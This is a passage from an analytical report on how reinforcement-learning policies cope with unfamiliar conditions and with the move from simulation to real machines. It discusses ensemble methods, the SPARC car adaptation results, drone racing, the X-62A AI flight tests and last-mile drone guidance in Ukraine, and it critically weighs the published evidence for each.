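An ordinary image classifier, trained by supervised learning, would mislabel some of the same pictures, but it labels each picture only once, so each error counts once. Choosing the most probable label gives it the best chance of being right, however uncertain that label is. In the game, a policy can repeat an error, but each wrong guess also rules out a label. If the first guess is right 80 per cent of the time and ten guesses are allowed, a policy that keeps repeating its first guess loses two points per picture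 on average. A policy whose second guess was always right would lose 0.2 points, the same as a classifier that lost one point per error.

### Ensembles that disagree

Developers can rarely calculate P(M | D) for a realistic problem. Ghosh's team approximated it with an algorithm called LEEP, which trains several policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises each policy for differing too much from the combined policy. To combine the policies, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescales the results to add up to one. With two possible actions, A and B, if one policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, the combined policy takes A about 53 per cent of the time. If both give A 0.9, it stays at 90 per cent. Disagreement therefore makes the behaviour more random, which helps a policy without a memory to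 stop repeating an error.

The team tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. Each policy trains on 200 levels and then plays new ones. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) later compared LEEP on all 16 games with PPO, a standard training algorithm, and ExpGen, the paper's own method. In Maze and Heist, a score of 10 means the policy solved every level.

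| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | LEEP, new levels | ExpGen, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

LEEP improved on PPO in Maze and Heist but did worse in 13 of the 16 games. PPO's score on new Heist levels is below the 3.5 that counts as trivial performance. Ghosh's team had tested LEEP on four games, chosen because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test scores. In Miner, LEEP scored only 1.9 even on its training levels, so it had barely learned the game. LEEP compared better with PPO when the training time was doubled, beating it in five of the ten games tested.

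ExpGen uses ten policies trained separately for reward. When too few of them agree on an action, another policy, trained to visit as many different places as possible, takes over for a random number of steps. This exploration policy generalised well. In Maze, its score was only 1.7 per cent lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 38.8 per cent lower for a policy trained to reach the goal. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced the exploration policy with random moves, ExpGen's Maze score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, not far above PPO's 5.6. Most of the improvement over PPO therefore came from the learned exploration policy.

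The number of policies that had to agree was set separately for each game and ranged from one to eight out of ten. An army would have to choose this number before seeing the new base. Agreement can also be misleading, because policies trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. If no training site had snow, all ten policies might treat a snow-covered ditch as flat concrete.

### Inferring hidden conditions from recent experience

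A policy with memory can use recent events as evidence about its surroundings. If a vehicle brakes gently and slides further than usual, the ground is probably slippery, and the policy can slow down before the next corner. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with training one fixed behaviour across many different environments, which tends to produce a compromise that is suboptimal in each.

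Adding a memory is not enough. In the 2023 Maze tests, PPO with a memory scored 5.4 on new levels, slightly less than without one. Zisselman and colleagues also took a policy with a memory and trained it on 128 mazes whose walls and goal it could not see. It solved 85 per cent of those mazes, apparently by working out from its own movements which one it was in. But it had not learned how to explore, and on new mazes it did no better than a random policy.

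In imitation learning, developers can encourage exploration by limiting what the human demonstrator knows. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, hid part of the scene from demonstrators but left it visible in the recordings used for training. Demonstrators saw only their immediate surroundings in maze games, and they had to insert a peg with a real robot arm without seeing the shape of the hole. This made them search, and policies trained on their recordings did better on mazes and pegs that were not in the training data than policies trained on recordings of fully informed demonstrators.

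The paper also proves an upper limit on the performance gap. The limit's term for new tasks grows with √(I/m), where I is the task information available to the demonstrator and m is the number of demonstrated tasks. Halving I reduces that term as much as doubling m does, provided the demonstrator can still complete the task. For the patrol vehicle, reducing I would mean recording drivers who have not been told which track is open.

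### One policy for a hundred unfamiliar cars

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptation on a larger scale in the racing simulator *Gran Turismo 7*. It ranked about 500 cars by how unusual they were in features such as mass, size, weight distribution and type of drive. The policies trained on the roughly 400 most ordinary cars and were tested on the remaining 100, which included a racing kart and a heavy pickup truck.

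SPARC trains two policies at the same time. An expert policy receives a description of the car, and part of its network condenses that description into a short numerical code. An adapter policy receives no description and learns to estimate the code from the last 50 observations and actions. Only the adapter drives in the test. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), an earlier method, trains the expert first and the adapter afterwards.

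The table gives the share of unfamiliar cars that completed a lap, followed by the average lap time relative to the game's built-in driver. A lower time is better, and a car that failed to finish counts as 2.0. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Policy and its inputs in the test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2%, 1.064 | 81.9%, 1.175 | 100%, 0.956 |
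| With recent history | 92.6%, 1.083 | 86.7%, 1.120 | 99.3%, 0.955 |
| RMA, with recent history | 97.1%, 1.056 | 78.0%, 1.300 | 100%, 0.967 |
| SPARC, with recent history | 98.1%, 1.049 | 89.0%, 1.120 | 100%, 0.963 |
| "Oracle", with car description | 90.9%, 1.135 | 89.6%, 1.118 | 85.3%, 1.135 |

The share of cars that finished was about 1 percentage point higher with SPARC than with RMA at Grand Valley, and 11 points higher at the 25-kilometre Nürburgring. However, SPARC's average lap time at the Nürburgring was almost the same as the simpler history-based policy's. Eleven per cent of the unfamiliar cars still failed to finish, compared with 4 per cent of the familiar ones. On the short rallycross track, adaptation did not make the cars faster.

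A game update in March 2025, which the researchers had not designed, provides stronger evidence. It changed how cars behave, and the team tested its existing policies at Grand Valley without retraining them. The share of unfamiliar cars that finished fell from 93 to 75 per cent for the policy without history and from 94 to 73 per cent for the simpler history-based policy. It fell from 95 to 82 per cent for RMA, but only from 98 to 97 per cent for SPARC. Two of the policies with larger drops also had access to recent history, so SPARC's advantage must come from how it learned to use that history.

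In another experiment, the team varied one car's engine power and mass by up to 25 per cent in training and up to 50 per cent in testing. SPARC completed 99.9 per cent of the settings outside the training range, and RMA completed 99.2 per cent. The hardest settings were light cars with powerful engines. SPARC also did better than the other policies on two of three simulated walking and running machines in strong winds.

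These tests covered changes in the vehicle, its tyres, the simulated physics and the wind. Each new car is a new platform in the sense used for the patrol vehicle, but an easy one, because every car accepts the same two control commands. The researchers trained longer for the Nürburgring than for the other tracks, which implies that each track had its own policy and that the tests did not include unfamiliar tracks. The tests also did not include a new task, camera images or a physical machine. Grooten and colleagues name trials on real robots as a next step.

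Each car also kept the same properties throughout a run. Biedenkapp argues that research of this kind usually treats hidden conditions as fixed physical quantities, although real conditions can change abruptly, as when a robot steps off a path onto grass. Just after the change, a policy that relies on its last 50 steps would still be using evidence from the path. Biedenkapp also wants policies to account for roles and rules, such as a speed limit that begins at a border. A policy cannot detect such a rule change from tyre grip, so it would need that information from another source.

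### Detecting unfamiliar conditions and handing over

A policy can also hand over control, or stop, when conditions look unfamiliar. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) measures uncertainty with a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The software passes one observation o through the network N times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and compares the resulting action probabilities:

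U(o) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_a p_i(a | o) ln[ p_i(a | o) / p̄(a | o) ]

Here p_i(a | o) is the probability of action a on pass i, and p̄ is the average over all passes. If half the passes give route A a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, U is about 0.37. If every pass gives both routes 0.5, U is zero, because the passes agree. The measure therefore distinguishes disagreement between passes from a consistent tie between actions. It works only for policies that output a probability for each action, so a network that outputs a single steering angle would need changes. The paper combines the measure with a planner based on a small language model.

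Someone has to choose the value of U that triggers a handover. A detector might catch 90 per cent of unfamiliar situations and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of familiar ones. If 20 situations in 1,000 were unfamiliar, it would catch 18, miss 2 and raise 49 false alarms, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. A lower threshold would catch more unfamiliar situations but interrupt the patrol more often.

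The fallback must also work in the conditions that triggered it. A ground vehicle can often stop safely, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air. A human operator needs a working radio link and enough time to understand the situation. A backup planner may be just as untested in the new surroundings as the policy it replaces.

### When the first mistake cannot be undone

The average of 1.2 attempts at the fork assumes that the vehicle survives a wrong choice. If the water destroys it, the policy with a memory succeeds 80 per cent of the time, as often as the one that always takes A. More generally, if a wrong first choice is final with probability q, the policy with a memory has a success rate of 0.8 + 0.2(1 − q).

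In the experiments above, mistakes had minor consequences. A wrong label lost one point, and a simulated car that left the track could start again. Zisselman and colleagues warn that a policy should explore cautiously during use when a wrong action can lead to disaster. They suggest adding a second ensemble that estimates how good each action is compared with the alternatives, so that the policy can avoid actions that the ensemble's members agree are dangerous.

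The epistemic POMDP can include such losses in the reward. If losing the vehicle is as bad as losing 100 hours of patrol, a 20 per cent chance of flooding justifies spending up to 20 hours on a conclusive check. If the estimated chance is 1 per cent, only one hour is justified. An overconfident policy would therefore skip necessary checks, and its memory would be of no use once the vehicle was lost.

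The delay or harm caused by adaptation also depends on what the machine has to find out. A vehicle can test its grip on the road by braking gently at low speed, and it loses only a few seconds if the road is slippery. An attack drone cannot harmlessly test whether it has identified the right target by striking it, so before it strikes, it must have any evidence that could change its decision.

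## From simulation to a real machine

A policy that learns by trial and error makes its worst mistakes early in training, so developers let it make them in a simulator, where crashes damage no hardware. Modern simulators can also run thousands of copies of a robot at once, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the field. Air forces have the further reason that data from real military aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026). However, the policy faces a distribution shift the first time it controls a real machine.

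### Where the gap arises

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, in what the sensors report and what follows each action. The performance gap, which is the sim-to-real gap defined earlier, is the effect of that difference on a particular policy. A large reality gap can go with a small performance gap. For example, a patrol vehicle that never exceeds walking pace will lose little performance if its simulator has the wrong friction for wet grass. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore argue that a perfect simulator, which is unattainable, is also unnecessary if the policy tolerates the remaining differences.

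Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and the distortion that some shutters cause in fast motion. Simulators usually add sensor noise as random errors of a fixed size, but a real depth camera loses data in patches, particularly at the edges of objects.

Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded force at once, but real motors lag, respond poorly to very small commands and weaken as battery voltage drops. The manufacturer's firmware may also filter commands in ways that outsiders cannot inspect. Contact with the ground is hard to model because real materials deform and friction changes with speed.

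Simulator errors also harm planning, but less visibly. Training rewards whatever raises the score, including tricks that work only because the simulator is wrong. For example, simulated people tend to follow fixed patterns with a few basic reactions. If simulated guards always step aside, the patrol vehicle may learn to plan routes straight through them.

These errors accumulate with every decision, as the simulation lemma showed. A racing drone that issues 500 motor commands a second makes about 8,000 decisions in 16 seconds. For the lemma to limit the change in the drone's return to 0.1, the simulator's transition probabilities would have to be right to within about one part in 80,000 at each step. Nobody can guarantee that accuracy for a real drone, so engineers either narrow the gap between simulator and drone or train policies to tolerate it, and then test the policy in flight.

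### Randomising the simulator

In domain randomisation, the policy trains in many versions of the simulator. At the start of each run, the software draws new values for such things as mass, friction, motor strength, delay and lighting. Training then maximises the average return over those draws:

max over π of E_ξ [ J_ξ(π) ]

where ξ is one set of drawn values and J_ξ(π) is the policy's expected return under them. This is less cautious than the distributionally robust training described earlier, which maximises the worst case. Developers do not have to measure the gap exactly, but they have to guess its limits, since the method relies on the real machine falling inside the ranges or close to them. They also need a simulator they can adjust at will and the freedom to generate many environments, as Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues point out in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization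 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Researchers had used the technique on drones, robot hands and four-legged robots well before 2025. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) measured its drawbacks. A team at Delft University of Technology trained small neural networks to race two quadcopters, a 3-inch and a 5-inch model, around a figure-of-eight course with seven gates. The smaller drone had about half the larger one's thrust-to-weight ratio. The researchers estimated each drone's physical parameters from manual flights, then trained policies while varying every parameter by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent around those estimates. They trained a fifth, general policy on ranges wide enough to cover both drones. Each policy made three 12-second flights, with these results for the 3-inch drone.

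| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5–7 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 |
| General policy | 42 | 31 |

The policy trained without variation tied for first place in simulation but came last in flight, so an engineer who went by simulated scores alone could have picked the one policy that did not work. Aljalbout and colleagues list the correlation between simulated and real scores as a test of whether a simulator can guide design. Across these five policies it is about −0.5. Excluding the policy trained without variation raises it to about +0.5, although there are too few points to settle much.

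Wider ranges of variation narrowed the gap between simulation and flight but also reduced speed. The 30 per cent policy lost only four gates between simulation and flight, while the 10 per cent policy lost seven or eight but still passed more in flight. The general policy was the slowest of the four that worked on the 3-inch drone because it had to fly both machines. In 1,000 simulated runs on the other drone, each specialised policy crashed at least 99.8 per cent of the time, even with 30 per cent variation.

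External cameras tracked the drones and supplied their positions, so the experiment did not test the perception gap. It tested only whether a policy with good information could cope with real motors, air and batteries. The policy coped with the batteries, since the number of gates passed barely changed on the third flight of each set, which used a nearly empty battery.

### Measuring the machine

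System identification narrows the gap instead of training around it. Engineers record how the real machine responds to commands and adjust the simulator's parameters until it responds in the same way. To check the fit, they can replay recorded commands in the simulator and compare the two paths:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖ s_t(sim) − s_t(real) ‖²

where s_t is the machine's state at step t and T is the number of steps. A large E is a strong sign of a large reality gap, and calculating it requires no new flights.

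The method assumes that the simulator's equations are right and only its parameters are wrong. The 0 per cent policy in the Delft experiment shows how much can depend on that assumption, because its simulator used parameters measured on the same drone. When the equations themselves are wrong, engineers can train a second network to predict the remaining error and add its output to the simulator's. Researchers have done this for the aerodynamic forces on fast quadcopters and for soft robot arms. However, making a model equally accurate everywhere may not be worth the effort. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which models that were accurate near high-return behaviour produced better control than models with uniform accuracy.

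The main drawback of fitting a simulator to measurements of a real vehicle is that the measurements must be repeated. Motors wear, batteries age, and a repaired drone may no longer match the measurements on file. Although an army can remeasure its own vehicles as often as it likes, it cannot measure the mud at a base it has not yet reached.

### Training curricula

A policy that starts training on the hardest terrain may never receive enough reward to learn anything. A training curriculum orders the environments, usually from easy to hard. Some curricula also widen the ranges used in domain randomisation as the policy improves.

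Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, tested an explicit curriculum called PATH on a simulated two-legged walker. Eight numbers described each terrain, including the size of its gaps, stumps and stairs. PATH started the walker on easy ground and raised one or more of these numbers whenever its average return passed a threshold. If the walker failed to improve within a set number of attempts, PATH abandoned that sequence of terrains and began another. A later phase concentrated on terrains where the walker's recent returns had been better than expected, a sign that it had more to learn there.

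After 20,000 training updates, a policy trained with PATH solved 11 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen terrains, compared with 1 per cent for plain domain randomisation and 4 per cent for the best competing curriculum. The same policy earned about 90 per cent of the normalised return on five classes of test terrain taken from earlier research. A buyer who saw only that second result would get a much more favourable impression of how the policy copes with unfamiliar ground. In a simpler maze task, PATH solved 99.4 per cent of new layouts, but randomisation alone solved 95 per cent, so a curriculum had little room to improve on it.

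A curriculum depends on somebody being able to rank environments by difficulty, and on the easier ones preparing the policy for the harder ones. It requires no assumption about the size of the sim-to-real gap, but it cannot close that gap if the simulator lacks the relevant physics. Designing the ranking takes work, and each update in PATH's second phase took nearly twice as long as in the first. Liu and Chen ran all their tests in simulation and left transfer to real machines to future work.

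### Real data and the Abu Dhabi race

Developers can also continue training on the real machine, or mix real recordings with simulated ones. This fine-tuning depends on a simulation close enough to reality for the first version to run without wrecking the machine, and on data that resemble the conditions of use. It requires machine time and staff, and causes breakages. Sometimes the owner of the target environment keeps its details secret and gives developers only a score. Usaratniwart and colleagues used such scores to adjust the reward function in training. In simulated control tasks, this worked about as well as domain randomisation with full access to the hidden environments, but each adjustment required further training and another round of scoring.

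The drone that won a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 combined several of these methods. Three years earlier, a drone called Swift had become the first autonomous machine to beat champion-level human pilots, reaching about 22 metres per second on an indoor track. Swift's developers had used motion capture to train part of its vision system. The organisers in Abu Dhabi banned external tracking and precise measurement of the track, and gave every drone a single camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft, which completed two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds and reached 28 metres per second.

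It also beat three human world champions in knockout heats. The organisers' results list no finishing time for the human pilot in any of those heats, or for the drone in the final, so the outcomes may have depended as much on failures to finish as on speed. The fastest human time in the last two rounds was 19.14 seconds.

The team trained the control network entirely in simulation, varying most physical parameters by 40 per cent or more. The network that found the gates in camera images trained on synthetic and hand-labelled real images in a ratio of seven to one. The team used flight data mainly to correct for shifts in the camera's angle after crashes and repairs. They flew the course with a slower, safer policy, then searched for the camera angles at which the mapped gates best matched the gates in the recorded images. In one recording that started with an error of about two degrees on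 each axis, 40 search steps raised the overlap between mapped and recorded gates from 0.64 to 0.78. This method works only if the surroundings contain objects of known shape and a cautious policy can already complete the course.

For each policy, the researchers ran 100 simulated races with 30 per cent variation. The simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates did not. All the policies succeeded in about 90 per cent of simulated runs, whereas the one that won the time trial finished five of its seven real flights. Both crashes happened when acceleration exceeded the sensor's range, which corrupted the drone's estimate of its position. After the team replaced the overloaded readings with predicted accelerations, the drone finished all three flights. Three flights are too few to show that the fault was fixed, but the crash rates clearly differed because the simulator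 represented the drone's perception errors poorly, even though it represented its motion well.

The winning system also depended on its setting. It located itself using the gates' rectangular outlines, and it could not detect other drones. In a four-drone race, it flew into another drone and came third.

### Simulated dogfights in 2020

The best-known military attempt at this transfer is in fighter control. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams fought one another at close range in simulated F-16s. The winner then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot, also in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's program, which came second. The program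 contained three policies, each trained with a different reward, and a fourth that selected which of them flew the aircraft. It beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five fights to nil.

The simulator gave each program the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining "health", all without sensor noise. A real pilot has to find the opponent by eye or with a sensor, can lose sight of it, and has no gauge showing the opponent's damage.

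The scoring was also simplified, and the simulator did not model individual shots. A program inflicted damage by keeping the opponent inside a two-degree cone ahead of its aircraft's nose, at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was (3000 − d)/2500, rising from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the fight. The trials therefore showed that reinforcement learning could produce excellent manoeuvres from perfect information. They did not test the perception gap, and they could not measure the control gap because no real aircraft flew.

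### The X-62A flights of 2022 and 2023

Real flights began in December 2022 under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that had run the trials. They used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. ACE's programs flew dogfights, and the laboratory's programs flew engagements beyond visual range. All opponents were simulated. Engineers could swap one program for another in minutes and fly a corrected version within hours.

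Four developers supplied the ACE software, and a safety pilot sat in the aircraft to take over if necessary. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Neither DARPA nor the laboratory said how large the differences were or whether they were in speed, turning, aiming or something else.

By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against a real, piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the official totals of 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the software during the dogfights.

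The software changes averaged nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Some may have been to safety limits and interfaces rather than the policies, but the 21 flights clearly did not all test the same version. They show that a team could find and correct faults quickly. They are weaker evidence of how often the final version would succeed, because flights with earlier versions were not trials of it.

Officials have not released the win–loss record. They cited national security and told reporters that the programs had "performed well in general", according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron argued that asking who won missed much of what the tests were for. Frank Kendall, the Air Force Secretary at the time, had been more direct, saying after a DARPA briefing that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according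 to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). He did not say how many of those wins came in flight and how many in simulation.

Shield AI, one of the four developers, has described a specific difference between simulation and flight. In *Autonomy for the World*, one of its engineers says test pilots found the software too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance. The engineers added it to training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. The software was thus fine-tuned using pilots' judgement of behaviour that the reward function did not account for. To qualify for flight, the software also had to achieve a kill rate above 90 per cent when attacking and a death rate below 10 per cent when defending. The company does not publish the corresponding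 results from the air.

The safety rules also made the flights a different task from the 2020 trials. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. In the trials, the minimum altitude was 1,000 feet, and damage rates were highest at distances between 500 and 1,000 feet. A policy that had learned to finish fights at that range would have had to stay farther away over Edwards.

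### Missile evasion and interception

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced another series, called Have Remy, in which learned policies flew the X-62A to dodge missiles. The fullest account is in the magazine Aerospace America. The company developed dozens of policies in simplified, randomised simulations and moved the best to more detailed ones. At least five policies then controlled the aircraft during about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off manually, chose a policy and a scenario on a tablet, and started the test. The policy flew until it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

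Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the onboard AI "detected" the missile, but the missiles existed only in software and the AI received a simulated warning. The flights therefore tested evasion with a real airframe, but not detection of a real missile.

Most of the manoeuvres, such as rolling upside down and pulling, were familiar to fighter pilots, but some were not. One policy turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which left the crew floating in their seats. That might be a discovery or an exploit of the simulated missile's weaknesses, and nobody can tell which without a better model of the missile or a real one.

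Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) cites more than 100 test points, billions of simulated missions and "robust sim-to-real transfer". Participants told Aerospace America that the method had transferred the policies from simulation to flight, and that the aim was never to evade every missile, since escape was impossible in some scenarios. The raw share of missiles evaded is therefore not a fair measure of the policies, but comparing it with the share evaded in simulations of the same scenarios would measure the gap directly. The company mentions algorithms that monitor how closely a policy's behaviour in the air matches its simulated performance, but it gives no figures from them.

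Later flights addressed part of the perception gap. In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared sensor pod that tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to a learned policy, which steered towards an intercept position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) adds that a parallel programme put another developer's software on the aircraft and tested stricter safety rules.

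Real sensor data make this test harder than the 2020 trials in one respect, but flying to an intercept position is simpler than winning a dogfight. The release does not include the number of attempts. Even 27 successes in 27 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 90 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and that estimate would apply only to similar targets in similar sky conditions.

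| Tests | Opponent or threat | Figures released | Missing from these accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | 12 flights | Size of the differences from simulation |
| September 2023 | Piloted F-16 | 21 flights in the whole series, no use of the safety switch in dogfights | Number of fights and who won |
| Autumn 2025 | Simulated missiles | Over 100 test points | Evasion rates in flight and in simulation |
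| April 2026 | Real T-38, infrared sensor | 27 intercepts in eight flights | Number of attempts |

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complete account of a different X-62A experiment, which tested a safety filter that sits between the pilot and the flight controls. The filter repeatedly calculates whether a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, could still keep the aircraft within its limits. If so, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the filter blends in more of the backup manoeuvre. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the filter kept the aircraft within all of them.

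The result is clear, with a stated method, a count of trials and a pass criterion. However, a human was flying, so it provides no evidence about learned control. The filter is also meant to supervise AI, and it would not require information about how a policy was trained. It does require an accurate model of the aircraft and a working backup manoeuvre, and engineers would have to supply both again for a different aircraft.

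### What one test aircraft shows about other tasks

Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said in 2024 that the lessons from ACE apply to "every task you could give to an autonomous system". This is plausible for test methods. The school has since used the same aircraft, with a safety crew and rapid software changes, for missile evasion and interception. But different teams built the software for dogfights, for combat beyond visual range and for missile evasion, and the published accounts describe no case in which a policy trained for one of these jobs performed another. DARPA's TIAMAT programme, by contrast, studies transfer directly.

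Reinforcement learning in simulation has produced policies that control a real fighter in several tasks. This is a substantial result, given that the first such flight took place only in December 2022. It suggests that developers could train a policy for another manoeuvring task if they had a good simulator and time to correct it. However, it is not enough to estimate how often that policy would succeed, and it is little evidence about tasks that depend on recognising objects, such as telling a military aircraft from a civilian one.

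The test conditions made the task easier. The airspace was reserved, so the policies did not have to handle unexpected traffic, and a floor of 10,000 feet kept them away from the ground. In the missile tests, the crew also decided when the task began and which policy suited it. On a mission, the machine or a remote operator would have to make that choice, and a wrong choice could have worse consequences than a clumsy manoeuvre. The safety pilot made it acceptable to fly policies that might fail, whereas an uncrewed aircraft would have only its automatic protections and perhaps a radio link.

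Moving the software to another aircraft raises the question the Delft team asked about its two quadcopters, whether a policy trained for one can fly the other. OJ Sanchez, who ran Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division when the company announced Have Remy, told Defense One that the project showed how a fully autonomous uncrewed aircraft could evade missiles. Such an aircraft might have less thrust, a different turning rate and no pilot to limit its acceleration. The specialised quadcopter policies crashed almost every time on the other drone, although both drones took the same four motor commands. A fighter's flight-control computer may mask some of the differences between aircraft, so the comparison is only suggestive.

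The X-62A could provide better evidence because its software can make it handle like other aircraft, including the MQ-20, an uncrewed jet. Testers could freeze one missile-evasion policy and fly it through the same scenarios with the F-16's handling and then with the MQ-20's. Since the task, airspace and software would stay the same, any drop in the evasion rate would come from the change of platform.

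## What the war in Ukraine shows about changing conditions

Unlike the X-62A, drones in Ukraine fly in whatever conditions they meet at the front. They also fly in far larger numbers, and nobody publishes a record of how each flight ended. The war therefore provides good evidence that conditions change and that developers have to respond, but few measurements of how well any one model performs in new conditions.

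### The last stretch of the flight

Most learned control in this war covers only the end of an attack. A pilot flies a small drone by video link, picks a target on the screen and hands over to software that steers the drone to it. Ukrainian forces call this last-mile navigation. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* puts this last stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot selected a moving car and let go of the control stick. The drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, then flew itself to the car. Its software takes over for the last 500 metres.

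Manual control requires a skilled pilot and a working radio link. Pilots get tired, hills and jamming interrupt the signal, and CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, which matter a great deal when the target is moving. Software on the drone avoids most of these problems during the final approach.

The task is also narrow. The software only has to reach an object that a person has already chosen, so it doesn't need to identify the object or determine whether it is military. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) explains that the homing system on Russia's mass-produced Molniya drone follows an object in the camera image without classifying it. Such a system depends less on training examples of particular vehicles, which probably helped it spread before more ambitious functions did. It can still lose its target. The Institute for the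 Study of War describes footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

### The estimate of 70 to 80 per cent

The best-known figures on the benefits of this function come from the 2025 CSIS study. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful engagements from around 10–20 per cent for drones that need constant manual control to around 70–80 per cent for drones that can complete the approach themselves. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, and says that several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the figures. The study describes no trial, gives no number of flights, and does not match the two groups of drones by pilot, target or weather.

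The size of the improvement depends heavily on which pilots are used for comparison. Frontline operators told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeeded in 10 to 15 per cent of missions, but highly skilled pilots reached 30 to 50 per cent. The guided drones' success rate of 70 to 80 per cent is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the skilled pilots, rather than the "three to four times" in the study's summary. If units gave their first guided drones to their best pilots, some of the measured gain came from the pilots' skill.

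The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, loses 40 before the pilot can select a target, and hits the target with 45 of the other 60. Its success rate is 75 per cent per engagement but 45 per cent per launch. CSIS does not specify which rate its interviewees had in mind. The definition of a hit is also loose. The guided drones only had to strike within a "reasonable radius", which is easier than hitting a tank's weakest point, as a pilot might try to do.

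The study also reports that guided drones often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. This does not separately confirm the success rates, because a rate of 12 per cent already implies about eight drones per hit, and a rate of 75 per cent implies about 1.3. Both claims may rest on the same impressions.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, gives a similar figure in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. He says his products raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent in preliminary results. He sells these products, and CSIS had interviewed him for its study, so the two estimates may not be independent.

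Another Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025, after almost two years of testing, that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the tactical drones used along the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. On small quadcopters it had trouble with moving targets, and the cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Two months earlier, CSIS had reported an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. The two sources may have been describing different products, but a buyer could not assume that the better result would hold on another drone.

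Last-mile guidance probably raises hit rates, because it keeps working after the radio link fails. The size of the effect is unknown, but a difference as large as the one CSIS reports would be easy to confirm. An army could switch the guidance on for a random half of a set of identical drones and record the result of every launch. With 20 launches in each group, 3 hits without guidance and 15 with it would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials if guidance made no difference. None of these sources reports such a trial.

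### Why training data are local

Following a chosen object is easier than recognising one, and recognition depends much more on the training data. The clearest example in the CSIS study comes from the Avengers team, a group of volunteers that later joined Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In early 2022, as Russian columns moved along Ukrainian roads, the team collected footage from fixed roadside cameras, labelled it, and trained models to recognise Russian equipment.

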